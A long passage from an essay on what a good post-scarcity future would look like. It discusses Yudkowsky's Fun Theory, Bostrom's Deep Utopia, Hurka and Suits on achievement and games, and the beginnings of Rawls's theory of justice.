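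Other readers thought he had drawn the contrast too sharply. One described boredom as a signal that the current activity has stopped serving one's other goals, and any agent with many goals and an unexplored world would need something like it. The objection seems right while a lot remains to be discovered. But it doesn't show that the agent would keep looking for new games after finding the one that served its goals best.

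Yudkowsky says that losing any one of the three qualities would destroy most of the expected value of the future. Eleven days later he published *Value is Fragile*, a post on the same theme. A simple case shows how one omission could remove so much value. If the best experience anyone has found is worth *b* and a civilisation repeats it *T* times, someone who doesn't care about repetition values the result at *Tb*, while someone who counts only the first occurrence values it at *b*. By the second measure, when *T* is a trillion, the civilisation has missed almost all the value it might have achieved.

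But the size of the loss depends on how much a repetition is worth. If each repeat keeps half the value of the first, the total is close to *Tb*/2, a loss of about half. Many people would give a repeat some value, since they would rather hear a favourite song twice than once. The thesis is most convincing for futures that contain exactly one thing, and less convincing for futures with some variety but less than Yudkowsky would like.

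### Hands, neighbours and consequences

Several of the other Laws start from the lives of hunter-gatherers, who used their whole bodies and senses. Yudkowsky therefore wants a world that resembles the savanna more than a windowless office, or else new bodies and brains that suit new surroundings equally well. Hunter-gatherers also strung their own bows and played their own music. Writers about the future tend to list what machines will do for people, and he wants them to ask what people could do for themselves with tools they understand. *David Udell's Shortform* describes a harsher future, drawn from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, in which machines are better than us even at our leisure activities and studying from books is just masochism.

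Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of around fifty, where most people could be the best at something and had some influence over what the group did. Both are rare for people who compete with billions of others. Yudkowsky is also wary of perfect artificial lovers, because replacing other people with something easier would simplify life in the wrong way. Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and our sympathy for them makes dealing with them unlike operating a machine.

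The events of a life should also form a story. A series of excellent video games doesn't form one if nothing in each game affects the next. The inhabitants should look forward to the future without knowing exactly what it holds, so that some improvements surprise them. They will seldom have anyone to rescue, but they can still care about their friends, about truth and about shared projects. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky worried that love might lose something in a world where nobody you love is ever in danger. He suggested that people could still play very elaborate games in which they helped one another reach goals they badly wanted, and conceded that this might require keeping some unhappiness.

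He would also keep some pain, at least in stories. A hot stove could leave a painful blister, but a moment's inattention would no longer put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

The Laws are easier to judge when applied to a particular day. Ama lives in a rich valley where nobody is ill or poor, and the village wants a footbridge. In one version of her Tuesday, machines build the bridge before she wakes. She spends the day climbing in a simulated mountain range, which is different every morning and disappears at dusk, and has dinner with an artificial companion who finds all her jokes funny. In the other version, she and three neighbours have been building a stone bridge by hand since spring. The wooden frame supporting the arch has sagged overnight. Ama finds the fault, quarrels with one neighbour about how to mend it, needs his help anyway, and goes home wet with the arch still unfinished.

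Scores from 0 to 2 on five of the Laws might look like this:

| Law | Ready-made bridge | Hand-built bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Challenge in place of drudgery | 2: the climb stretches her skill | 1: one hour of thought, six of hauling |
| 4. Novelty that teaches | 0: new scenery, same moves | 2: she learns why frames sag |
| 10. Using one's own strength | 1: her own effort, in a world she can't understand | 2: her own hands and simple tools |
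| 12. Lasting consequences | 0: the mountains vanish | 2: people will cross for decades |
| 21. Dealing with other minds | 0: the companion always agrees | 2: she must persuade a neighbour |
| Total | 3 | 9 |

The totals are rough, since Yudkowsky gives the Laws no weights and leaves their "simultaneous solution" as an exercise for the reader. They also don't count against simulation itself. One commenter pointed out that people can learn from virtual experiences, talk about them afterwards and share them with others. If Ama climbed with real friends in a range that was still there the next day, the first version would score much better. A hedonist would ignore the table and compare how the days felt hour by hour, and the first may well have felt better.

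### Help that leaves nothing to do

Now suppose the system that runs the valley chose Ama's timber because it had calculated that the frame would sag just enough to teach her something. Her day would feel exactly the same, but Yudkowsky would think it worse, because people can want to steer their own lives and not merely to believe that they do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) argues that help from someone far stronger can weaken the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. Such help can also be so reliable that people stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do.

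His example is a powerful AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, hands you $250, and leaves. On one view the AI has hardly interfered, since you made 99.975 per cent of the money. On another view you controlled nothing. If *w* is what you earn and the AI predicts it perfectly, you end up with

*w* + (1,000,000 − *w*) = 1,000,000,

whatever *w* is. Had you been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and paid the whole sum. An AI that gave everyone a flat million would leave you with *w* + 1,000,000, and every dollar you earned would be a dollar more. It would give you four thousand times as much money and interfere less.

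Defenders of the first view can reply that once the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, you really can stop working, and then you will have only $250. Which side is right depends partly on how to think about choices that somebody has already predicted, and decision theorists disagree about that. Yudkowsky also accepts that a flat million would be objectionable if the AI gave it because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750. If so, two helpers could do the same thing but interfere to different degrees, depending on how they decided to do it. One commenter suggested a simpler test, asking how the helper would have acted if you had worked harder or less hard. This test keeps most of what is plausible in the second view, and people can apply it to a government as well as to an AI.

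Yudkowsky took his solution from law, where judges follow precedent even when they could improve on it, so that people know what their contracts mean and can plan. In the same way, a powerful helper could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them alone. People would learn how the rules work and build accordingly, as aircraft designers do with gravity, instead of asking for exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it.

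This is close to the political ideal of the rule of law. Liberals usually defend predictable law as protection against the arbitrary power of officials, whereas Yudkowsky defends it because he thinks a life under constant expert management would be less worth living. Existing states do badly by his standard because no one person can know all their regulations. In the comments he proposed that the entire law be short enough for one person to read in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. When a reader suggested that the best tax code would take about a page, another replied that any tax code he would like to live under would need far more than several dozen pages.

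A harder objection is that good rules may not be simple. "No one suffers unbearable pain" is a short rule, but applying it takes intelligence, because something has to recognise unbearable pain and decide what to do about it. People might therefore still end up living under an alien mind. One reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, and we can predict them because we think as they do. But that helps only while whoever applies the rules thinks roughly like us, and beings cleverer than humans would be harder to predict.

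Stable rules also leave open who chooses them. Yudkowsky wants a good initial choice to settle most of what follows, so whoever makes that choice would have more influence than any later government. He admires bands of fifty, which gives him a reason to let many people take part, because having a say is part of a good life. But people left out would have a different complaint, that nobody had asked them, even if the rules suited them perfectly.

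### The extra lion

Good rules would not be enough if people had to live beside beings who did everything better. Yudkowsky's example in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is the Culture, the rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its human citizens are healthy and beautiful, live for about four hundred years, and can release drugs into their own brains at will. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and cities and provide what citizens ask for.

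Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children come to Narnia to overthrow a witch, but the lion defeats her and could have done so without them. Because of the Minds, the people of the Culture are likewise no longer the main characters in their own history. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the Culture justifies its pleasant life by its good works among poorer civilisations. Yudkowsky finds this justification unstable. If relieving suffering is the only point of living, life has no point once the suffering ends, and the Minds would be better at relieving it anyway.

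He would either keep superior minds off the humans' playing field or create people who don't feel overshadowed by them. He doesn't want to forbid greater intelligence, and he expects people to grow into something like Minds at their own pace. A commenter objected that, among billions of people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible and will soon outshine everyone else just as a Mind would. Stopping that person means limiting what they may do with their own brain to protect other people's pride, which seems much harder to defend than declining to build a Mind.

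Another commenter argued that humans need the Minds because people who want power keep taking over societies that run themselves. If so, safety may be worth losing main-character status. Yudkowsky sets this tradeoff aside by asking whether you would want the Minds if you could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. Many people would say no, but their answer doesn't show how much danger they should accept to avoid being overshadowed.

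### Whose idea of fun?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom. He commented that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that if they want a new car or a promotion, they want it for the status, not to learn anything. Someone replied that these people's lives vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that almost nobody could stand real repetition. Still, Hanson's examples suggest that the appetite for learning differs greatly from person to person, and a writer who spends his days on hard problems may overestimate how common it is.

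Yudkowsky could accept this, because he says he is concerned with how boredom should work in the long run, not how our brains now produce it. But then he needs a reason to prefer his version of boredom. His standard is what people would want, on reflection, for themselves and others. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* starts there because we can judge only by the values we already hold, though on reflection we may decide to drop some, such as bloodlust.

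That makes the theory more than a survey of tastes, but it also means the argument can fail for someone who reflects and disagrees. One reader of *Complex Novelty* wrote that he was horrified by an eternity of proving useless theorems, but not by endless artificial bliss. Yudkowsky can say that this reader hasn't thought about it enough or that his values really are different, but neither reply shows that the reader is mistaken. Yudkowsky also tells writers that a better world should shock them, as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin, and that they are doing well if their ideals change as they imagine it. Someone who takes that advice can hardly rule out bliss just because it repels him at first.

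*Against Against Boredom*, a later essay on LessWrong, quotes a more direct hedonist proposal that people could edit boredom out of life once technology can do little more to improve it. The essay answers with a deliberately simplified theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. Under this theory, an agent stuck in one state does badly however it feels. In the discussion, one commenter objected that removing boredom serves our feelings and not our wellbeing, and another remark was that we could just fill the world with interesting things.

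A hedonist won't accept the first reply, since she thinks wellbeing consists of feelings. The second works as long as interesting things take little energy to provide. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that some people are content with *Mario Kart* while others always need the new *Final Fantasy*, and that the second group may use far more energy to have fun. He wondered whether they should get more than half of the available energy. A hedonist would see removing their boredom as an obvious way to save energy.

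Yudkowsky's position is also weaker than it looks, because he accepts some edits to boredom. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he allows a mind that can observe its own workings to switch off its boredom with those workings, and calls this "philosophically acceptable". He rejects switching boredom off altogether, presumably because that would let a mind stop seeking new things, whereas the smaller change helps it move on to them. That explains the distinction to someone who already values new things, but doesn't give the hedonist a reason to value them.

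Some people want peace. A former Bible student objected to Yudkowsky's jokes about hymns because the Gospels promise rest to the weary, which is just what a peasant might want. Others defended eating strawberries every six months, and the musician who has studied one Bach partita all his life and still loves it. Yudkowsky might say that the musician is still learning, and he may be right. It is harder to say this about a monk who has sung the same psalms for fifty years and wants only to go on singing them. If everyone who happily repeats something turns out to be learning from it, the demand for novelty rules out nothing that anybody enjoys. If the monk is not learning, then by that standard his life is worse than he thinks, which is hard for Yudkowsky to claim because he appeals to what people want on reflection.

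The demand for challenge, novelty and growth is easier to defend for a civilisation than for each of its members. A single monk makes a valley more varied, but most people would consider a galaxy of identical monks a waste.

### The three futures again

The bliss future, which the hedonist ranked first, ranks far below the others here. Its minds are conscious, but they lack sympathy and boredom, two of the three qualities that Yudkowsky thinks are essential to a good future. On the strict view that repetitions add no value, adding more such minds hardly improves this future.

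The free and abundant society could be excellent or disappointing, depending largely on who governs it and whether anything remains for people to do. Science is still advancing and there are many cultures to join, so nobody has to run out of new things to learn. The society is close to what Yudkowsky hopes for if people direct their own lives under rules they understand and can keep growing. But if something like the Minds runs it, it has the same problem as the Culture, however happy everyone is.

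The modest just society does better under fun theory than it did under hedonism. Its people depend on one another, their choices have lasting effects, and no superior being overshadows them. They also do tedious jobs, suffer illnesses they learn nothing from, and die at about ninety, having missed most of the fun that is possible. Yudkowsky would want to cure the illnesses and lengthen the lives before calling it a good future, but he might still choose an ordinary day there over one in an abundant society where machines had already built all the bridges.

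## Achievement, purpose and meaning when nothing needs doing

Ama and her neighbours have spent months on a bridge arch that machines could have built overnight. Yudkowsky would approve because they learn from it. Other philosophers would say building a sound bridge by hand is a good way to spend part of a life, even if an afternoon in the simulated mountains would have felt better. They think a good future consists of worthwhile activity, understanding and close relationships, and that pleasure is at most one good among several.

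This is the objective list view applied to whole futures, and its defenders disagree about what belongs on the list. Of the theorists cited in *Games and the Good Life*, John Finnis and Martha Nussbaum include play, while James Griffin and Gwen Bradford include achievement. Perfectionists try to explain why these things belong on the list and stamp collecting doesn't. They think a life is good to the extent that someone develops and uses human capacities, above all reason, to a high degree. Knowledge and achievement count because understanding the world and changing it both take skill. Pleasure is harder for them to fit in, since animals without these capacities feel it too, and some perfectionists simply add it as a separate good.

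### What makes something an achievement

The highest level of Canada's national order of honour includes hockey players. *Games and the Good*, by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, asks what could justify admiring people for getting a puck into a net. Hurka, who wrote the first half, thinks the difficulty justifies it. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless some disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale.

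Hurka also makes a more abstract argument using Nozick's experience machine. People on the machine think they are curing cancer or climbing Everest, but these beliefs are false and they accomplish nothing. He concludes that they lack a "rational connection to reality", which consists of knowledge and achievement. People have knowledge when their beliefs match the world for good reasons, and they achieve something when they make the world match a goal, again for good reasons and not by luck.

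To compare achievements, he offers a simple model. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. If *s*ᵢ is the number of goals beneath goal *i*, the value of the whole is

*V* = Σ (1 + *s*ᵢ).

Suppose a climber reaches a summit by way of two camps, and each camp requires two smaller successes, such as crossing an icefall. The summit is worth 7, each camp 3 and each smaller success 1, so the climb is worth 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only 7, and someone who took a helicopter to the top might get 1. If bad luck stopped the climber just below the summit, she would keep 10.

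The same model works for knowledge, with explanations in place of means. Knowing a law that explains many facts is worth more than knowing the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches.

Hurka calls the model artificial, and it shouldn't be relied on much. If seven goals form a single chain, each a means to the next, the total is 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28, so collecting seven signatures in the right order would score higher than the climb. His refinements help. He would give extra credit for varied skills, for precision and for goals that extend over more time or more objects. He also thinks one might deny much value to steps that are all of the same kind, which would apply to Peer's table legs as well.

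He is more troubled by genocide, which can be difficult to organise, so he allows that perhaps only activities with good or neutral aims gain value from being difficult. He is also unsure why people admire weightlifters but not winners of pie-eating contests, when both depend partly on brute physical capacity.

Difficulty matters here because a task can be difficult even if nobody needs the result. Aristotle thought an activity that aims at a product could be no better than the product, which is why he ranked contemplation above making things. Hurka disagrees, and his example is golf. A ball being in a hole isn't good in itself, so if golf has any value besides the fun, it must lie in how the ball got there. Hurka also thinks it is good to love something for what makes it good, so an amateur who loves golf because it is hard gets a further good. John Tasioulas, in his half of the paper he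 wrote with Hurka, argues that the main good in games is play itself, and *Games and the Good Life* defends a view on which difficulty and play both count. The dispute matters less for a world of abundance than it might seem, because people could have both.

### The Grasshopper's argument

Hurka took his account of games from Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) retells Aesop's fable from the point of view of the grasshopper, which played all summer and had no food for the winter. Suits defined a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", although Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody can define.

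Suits's full definition of playing a game has three elements. The player aims at a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of achieving it; for example, a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole. And the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. Without this third element, a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine would count as playing a game.

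The Grasshopper bases his case against work on its purpose. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his argument that a prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, and tries to reduce the number of such sacrifices to zero. If she succeeds completely, she has nothing left to be prudent about. The purpose of work is therefore to make work unnecessary, and its justification has to come from some way of living that isn't work.

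Suits imagines a utopia in which, as Hurka describes it in the New Statesman (2019), people can have anything at once, whether a beautiful house or complete scientific understanding. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry, though he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. He has a goal, and he rejects the quickest way to reach it because he wants to do the building, so by Suits's definition he is playing a game. The same is true of anyone else who works for something they could have had without effort. Suits concludes that games would be people's main pursuit in utopia, and that playing them is therefore the supreme good.

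The part about effort is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far. People in this utopia could also listen to music, love their friends and think about what they know, and none of this requires an unnecessary obstacle. Even if they spent most of the day on games, that might only be because the more important jobs were finished. Hurka also rejects the conclusion, and thinks many other states and activities are about as valuable as games.

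Skepticus, the Grasshopper's disciple in Suits's book, objects that people don't want to be wholly grasshoppers or wholly ants, and that labour is valuable because it lets us play. The Grasshopper replies that the only argument against his way of life is that, at present, those who don't work die. He also suggests that carpenters, politicians and saints are already playing elaborate games without realising it. But someone who saws planks because he thinks a family needs a roof hasn't knowingly accepted an unnecessary obstacle, so he doesn't seem to meet Suits's definition of playing a game. If he found out that the roof would have appeared without him, he might well stop sawing. *Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019), an article that defends Suits, recommends that people look for challenges for their own sake. That is good advice for a chess player, but it doesn't fit the carpenter, who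 was working to keep a family dry.

Hurka thinks that of two equally difficult activities, the one that produces something good is better in itself as well as in its effects, so Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Tiger Woods. He takes from Derek Parfit the example of someone who spends his life trying to save Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life went better than if the city had sunk after his death. In Suits's utopia, people could go through every step of farming or medicine, but food and cures would be available at the push of a button, so nobody would ever really feed or cure anyone. Such a perfect world excludes one kind of good, but Hurka doesn't think this is a reason to avoid it. G. E. Moore held that compassion for real pain is better than compassion for imaginary pain, but it hardly follows that anyone should preserve real pain for the sake of compassion.

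John Danaher, an Irish academic who writes about law and technology, used Suits and Hurka in an essay for IEET, a technology institute, to claim that a life made up entirely of games would allow a kind of flourishing, though not the traditional kind. In his book *Automation and Utopia*, he argues that work makes most people miserable and proposes that we hasten its end. He considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with technology to keep up with machines, but according to the Dublin Review of Books he rejects it because it would leave us too dependent on technology and still working. He prefers a "virtual utopia" of games and simulated worlds. According to the science-fiction journal Vector, his reasons include human agency, stability, room for many different utopias and a continuing connection with the real world.

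According to Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Christopher Yorke asks what kinds of games Suits's utopians would play and thinks their utopia is unintelligible. It is easy to imagine chess there, but harder to imagine a contest in which nobody has to wonder about the outcome. Reviewers of Bostrom's later book took up this problem.

### From plenty to redundancy

Bostrom's book is about "the problem of utopia", which he defines as "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, *Deep Utopia*). He reaches it in stages, which Smith describes in a Times of Israel blog post, *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. Some utopias only improve government and culture. In a post-scarcity utopia there is plenty of everything, but people still have to work to make use of it. In a post-work utopia machines do the jobs.

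People have gained less leisure than John Maynard Keynes expected. Almost a century ago, he predicted that later generations would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less and have spent most of the productivity gains on consumption, much of it competitive. If one billionaire has a 200-metre yacht and another builds a 210-metre one, the first wants a longer one, and no amount of growth will satisfy both. But this demand won't keep people employed if machines do everything better and more cheaply, because the billionaires will use machines instead of hiring people.

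Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, thinks a society could cope with losing its jobs by teaching people to use leisure well. He points out that children and retired people already live without paid work, and nobody thinks of them as failures. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive. But people without jobs still have to make an effort to keep fit, learn Spanish or bring up their children. In what Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" world, no practical purpose requires human effort of any kind, so even these efforts become unnecessary. He calls this "deep redundancy" and the loss of jobs alone "shallow redundancy". Hammerton gives the examples of tiny robots that could condition your body while you slept and machines that could edit your brain so that you woke up knowing Spanish.

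In the last stage, which he calls a plastic utopia, people can also change their own bodies and minds at will. In the interview he compares practical needs, such as having to earn money and brush one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. These needs give shape to a life, and he wonders whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs".

### Reasons that a machine cannot take over

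He answers by adding one kind of value at a time. The Independent reports that he calls these "five rings of defence".

Bostrom puts pleasure first. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly, and that it might be the most important single thing. Second is what he calls experience texture, which means taking pleasure *in* something, such as beauty or a truth one has understood. People who value only pleasure or rich experience could stop there. Third is activity that people find worth doing whether or not it is useful, such as building sandcastles or watching birds.

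For the fourth, artificial purpose, he draws on the same feature of games that interested Suits. A machine can put a golf ball in the hole, but it can't achieve my goal for me if that goal is to get the ball there by swinging a club myself. So people can give themselves something to do by choosing goals that specify how they must be reached.

Purposes of this kind can seem fake because the player made them up. The fifth ring consists of purposes that come from other people and shared culture. Suppose Ann wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. Then Ann has a real reason to do it, and having a machine do it wouldn't give Ben what he wants. Bostrom admits that this simple case is a bit hokey, but thinks subtler versions are common. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding would be disappointed to learn that software wrote the speech. A tradition doesn't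 continue if robots perform its rituals in place of the congregation.

Deep redundancy therefore threatens only goals that we can state without saying who achieves them, such as "the patient recovers". It doesn't threaten a goal like "her old friend sits with her", which specifies who must do it. Many of the things people care about are already of this second kind, though people may not notice while there are still patients to cure. Bostrom compares "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars in daytime, because urgent needs outshine them.

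Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads the rings as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating, and he begins to find them gimmicky at the fifth. For example, A could pledge to be sad unless B climbs Everest. B would then have to climb it to rescue A, and A would have the satisfaction of giving B a purpose, but A would have created the problem just so that B could solve it. The couple at the wedding are different, because they would have wanted a friend's own words anyway. In a plastic utopia, though, people could remove any want they found inconvenient, so those who kept this one would be partly choosing to need their friends. That choice may not make the need less real. People today sometimes decide not to get over someone who has died, and we don't think their grief is fake.

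### Bringing up a child

Raising children is the hardest case for the five rings. In Bostrom's more radical scenario, machines do it better than humans, though The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* mentions it as something one might think would always be left to humans. Arena Magazine describes the nanny he imagines as emotionally responsive and "flawed in all the right ways". Suppose Marta could have such a nanny for her son Jonas.

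She now has a practical reason to leave the job to the nanny, since every evening she takes over leaves Jonas slightly worse off. She also loses what Hurka thought Suits's utopians would lose, because Jonas would have grown up healthy and kind without her.

Marta still enjoys her son's company and still understands him, though the nanny may understand him better. Raising him could also still have value as an achievement. Bringing up a child takes many years and many skills, and plenty can go wrong, so on Hurka's model it should score as high as almost anything people do. But Marta can only have this achievement by refusing help that would make it easier, for the sake of doing it herself, which would mean treating her son's childhood as a game in Suits's sense.

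Artificial purpose is a much better reason to climb a mountain than to bring up a child. A climber can refuse the helicopter because she is the one who will get the blisters. If Marta made bringing up Jonas harder to give herself a purpose, he would bear some of the burden, and he didn't agree to that.

Her best reason is that Jonas wants his mother. However good the nanny is, it can't be his mother, and Marta didn't invent his wish to keep herself busy. But a boy whom the nanny had looked after from birth might want the nanny. Bostrom discusses a similar worry about artificial friends. He feels the initial disgust himself but suspects it might be a generational hang-up, and he doesn't settle the matter. A defender of the objective list view can say more firmly that love between a parent and child is good for both of them, even if some other arrangement would have produced a calmer adult.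 It still matters how much better the nanny would do, since most people would let Marta read the bedtime stories badly but would want the nanny to watch the swimming pool.

### Games without suspense

Mountaineering seems an easier case. People still climb mountains, even though they can already hire a helicopter to the top. Alexander accepts this for Everest, but he doubts that sport in general would last. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training. Once scientists understand both completely, a computer could predict exactly what each lifter will lift in two years, and the gold medal would go to whichever of the genetically best lifters missed the fewest training sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one, and it would be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage.

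On Hurka's account, the lifter's achievement should survive a perfect forecast, because the lifter still has to lift the weight. The spectators' excitement might not survive it. The achievement is also smaller if the lifter trains by following instructions that somebody else worked out, because much of the skill lay in working them out. Chess seems a more hopeful precedent, since people still play and watch it even though computers play far better. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nobody has yet found a way to tell two chess players in advance who will win.

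Alexander's favorite suggestion in Bostrom's book, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is that there could be zones where utopia doesn't apply, so that someone who fell into a crevasse would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changed her mind on the way down and begged for rescue, and whether the law should permit zones without even a safe word. A community would have to settle these questions, and he remarks that politics might itself be a source of meaning, one that Bostrom barely discusses.

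### Interest and meaning

A life can have purposes and still become dull. Bostrom distinguishes between how interesting an experience is and how enjoyable it is. He suggests that a few decades of study might use up the interest one person can get from Shakespeare. The pleasure of a cup of tea renews itself, and he imagines that "the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday" might be as good as one a century earlier. He is presumably answering Yudkowsky, since the number is one more than Peer's total of table legs.

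If interest is measured by how much people learn relative to what they already know, it declines from the age of one. A baby with a toy xylophone learns proportionally more in an afternoon than an adult does in a lecture. Bostrom isn't too worried about this, and compares a life that had stopped growing to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing different patterns under the same rules.

A reviewer on steve.blog (2024) argues that the interest need not run out, because each idea combines earlier ones and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the supply of fun. But in a post-instrumental world machines would find the good combinations first, so an endless supply of ideas would keep people interested but would not make them needed.

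Whether people could have meaningful lives when nothing needs doing depends on what meaning is. Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on the subject, thinks a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that on this theory life in his utopia would lack something essential. But people there could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities than we have, and Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", doesn't require anyone to produce value.

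Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. He also complains that Bostrom offers intense and varied experience to make up for a shortage of meaning without saying how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether it is enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom would probably reply that the book wasn't meant to go deeply into value theory. Bostrom says something similar in the interview, where he describes the book as an experience that should prepare people to think about such choices, not as an argument for a thesis. That description is fair, since the book includes fifty pages about a fox, but it leaves open how to weigh experience against meaning.

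A tale in the book makes the weighing look even harder. The world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees can't think how to benefit a thing with no preferences, so they add an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked, early on, to go back to being an ordinary heater. Perfectionists say it is good for a being to develop its capacities, but in a plastic utopia people could choose which capacities to have, so human nature would no longer settle what counts as developing well.

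### Whose utopia, and who runs it

Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds Bostrom's question hard to care about. He would rather know what far more capable creatures will do than what someone like himself might do among them. He also thinks Bostrom writes for people who share Bostrom's tastes, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and offers little to those who want honour, conquest or countless descendants. Hanson expects values to change at least as much as technology. He recalls that some people in the USSR hoped to find aliens because they assumed such clever beings would be communists.

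Another review of *Deep Utopia*, *Book review* on GreaterWrong, makes a similar complaint. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, but the reviewer thinks this is a stronger answer to the problem than the ones Bostrom develops at length.

Hanson may be right about how values will change, but the people who make the early decisions will have values much like ours, and Bostrom says he wrote partly for them. The objection from Eastern traditions seems stronger. If a person can live well without needing to be needed, then much of Bostrom's book mistakes a cultural habit for a permanent human requirement. Most parents, however, would find it harder to give up being needed by their children than to give up their jobs.

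Smith objects that Bostrom mostly ignores class. He writes that however equal people are in utopia, some will be more equal than others, and that owners who no longer need workers might abandon them. The GreaterWrong reviewer adds that Bostrom raises the danger of population growing until everyone is poor again, but leaves readers unsure how bad the choices would be. Bostrom replies in the interview that he deliberately set aside alignment, government and the treatment of digital minds so that somebody would finally ask what comes afterwards.

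The question of purpose when nothing needs doing is hard to separate from politics. Ann can spend her days on her friends and her traditions only if she has a secure share of what the machines produce. If an owner gives her that share as a favour, she has a practical reason to please him, so her world isn't post-instrumental by Bostrom's definition.

### What a perfectionist would choose

The bliss future does even worse here than under fun theory, because a strict perfectionist would find no human excellence in it. Someone whose list of goods includes pleasure would give it credit only for that.

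The free and abundant society probably ranks first, because its people could fill their lives with friendship, learning and difficult projects even if machines did all the necessary work. They might never have the satisfaction of saving someone who would otherwise have died. Hurka thinks a world without this good can still be better on balance than any world with it, and he seems to be right when people are this happy and well-informed.

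In the modest just society, doctors cure patients and farmers feed their neighbours, and no machine would have done this work if they hadn't. Keeping courts honest over generations is also a large and difficult achievement. A perfectionist would therefore rate an average life there much closer to one in the abundant society than a hedonist would. Still, the tedious jobs use few of people's capacities, and people with ordinary lifespans don't live long enough to learn or make most of what they could.

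## What theories of justice ask of a society, and what they leave open

Hedonists, perfectionists and Yudkowsky would each organise a society differently, and people who live together disagree about the good life at least as much as philosophers do. Suppose a monk and a climber live in the same valley. The monk needs silence on the cliff above his chapel, and the climber wants to bring her friends there every weekend. A third neighbour thinks both are wasting their lives and wants the council to tax them to fund an opera house. The council could never settle these disputes if it first had to find out which of the three was right about how to live.

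Theories of justice are for people in this position. A good theory would let them settle who may use the cliff and who pays for what, on grounds that all three can accept while still disagreeing about how to live. It would also specify when a state may use force, which matters here because the council can fund opera with money it takes from people who hate it.

### Rawls's two principles

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society together from behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows his class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Each wants to do as well as he can, but since nobody knows who he will turn out to be, nobody can rig the rules in his own favour. Rawls calls this situation the original position.

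He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote, that everyone else can have too. The second allows inequalities of wealth and power only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off group is as well off as possible, a condition known as the difference principle. The first principle takes priority, so a society may not give up anyone's freedom of conscience for higher incomes. In a 1990 preface, Rawls conceded that his case for the difference principle was weaker than his case for the liberties and fair opportunity.

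His main target was utilitarianism, which he thought treats a society as if it were one large person. A person can rationally accept a bad year for the sake of better ones later. But when a society makes the same trade, some people have the bad year and others have the better ones.

Rawls also reverses the order in which a hedonist reasons. The hedonist first decides what is good and then defines right action as whatever produces the most of it. Rawls settles the principles of justice first, and then counts a satisfaction only if people can have it without violating those principles. He calls this the priority of the right over the good. His example is a majority that abhors a minority's religious or sexual practices so much that the mere thought of them causes rage. Rawls gives that rage no weight, however many people feel it. A utilitarian has to weigh it, and can defend the minority only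 by showing that tolerance produces more satisfaction in the long run.

### Why the state may not choose the best life

People behind the veil need to want something, or they would have no basis for choosing. Rawls gives them only what he calls a thin theory of the good. They know they will have some plan of life, and that almost any plan is helped by "primary goods" such as liberty, opportunity, income and, above all, self-respect. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty may not want the income, and partly for such reasons Rawls later described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, not as what everyone desires.

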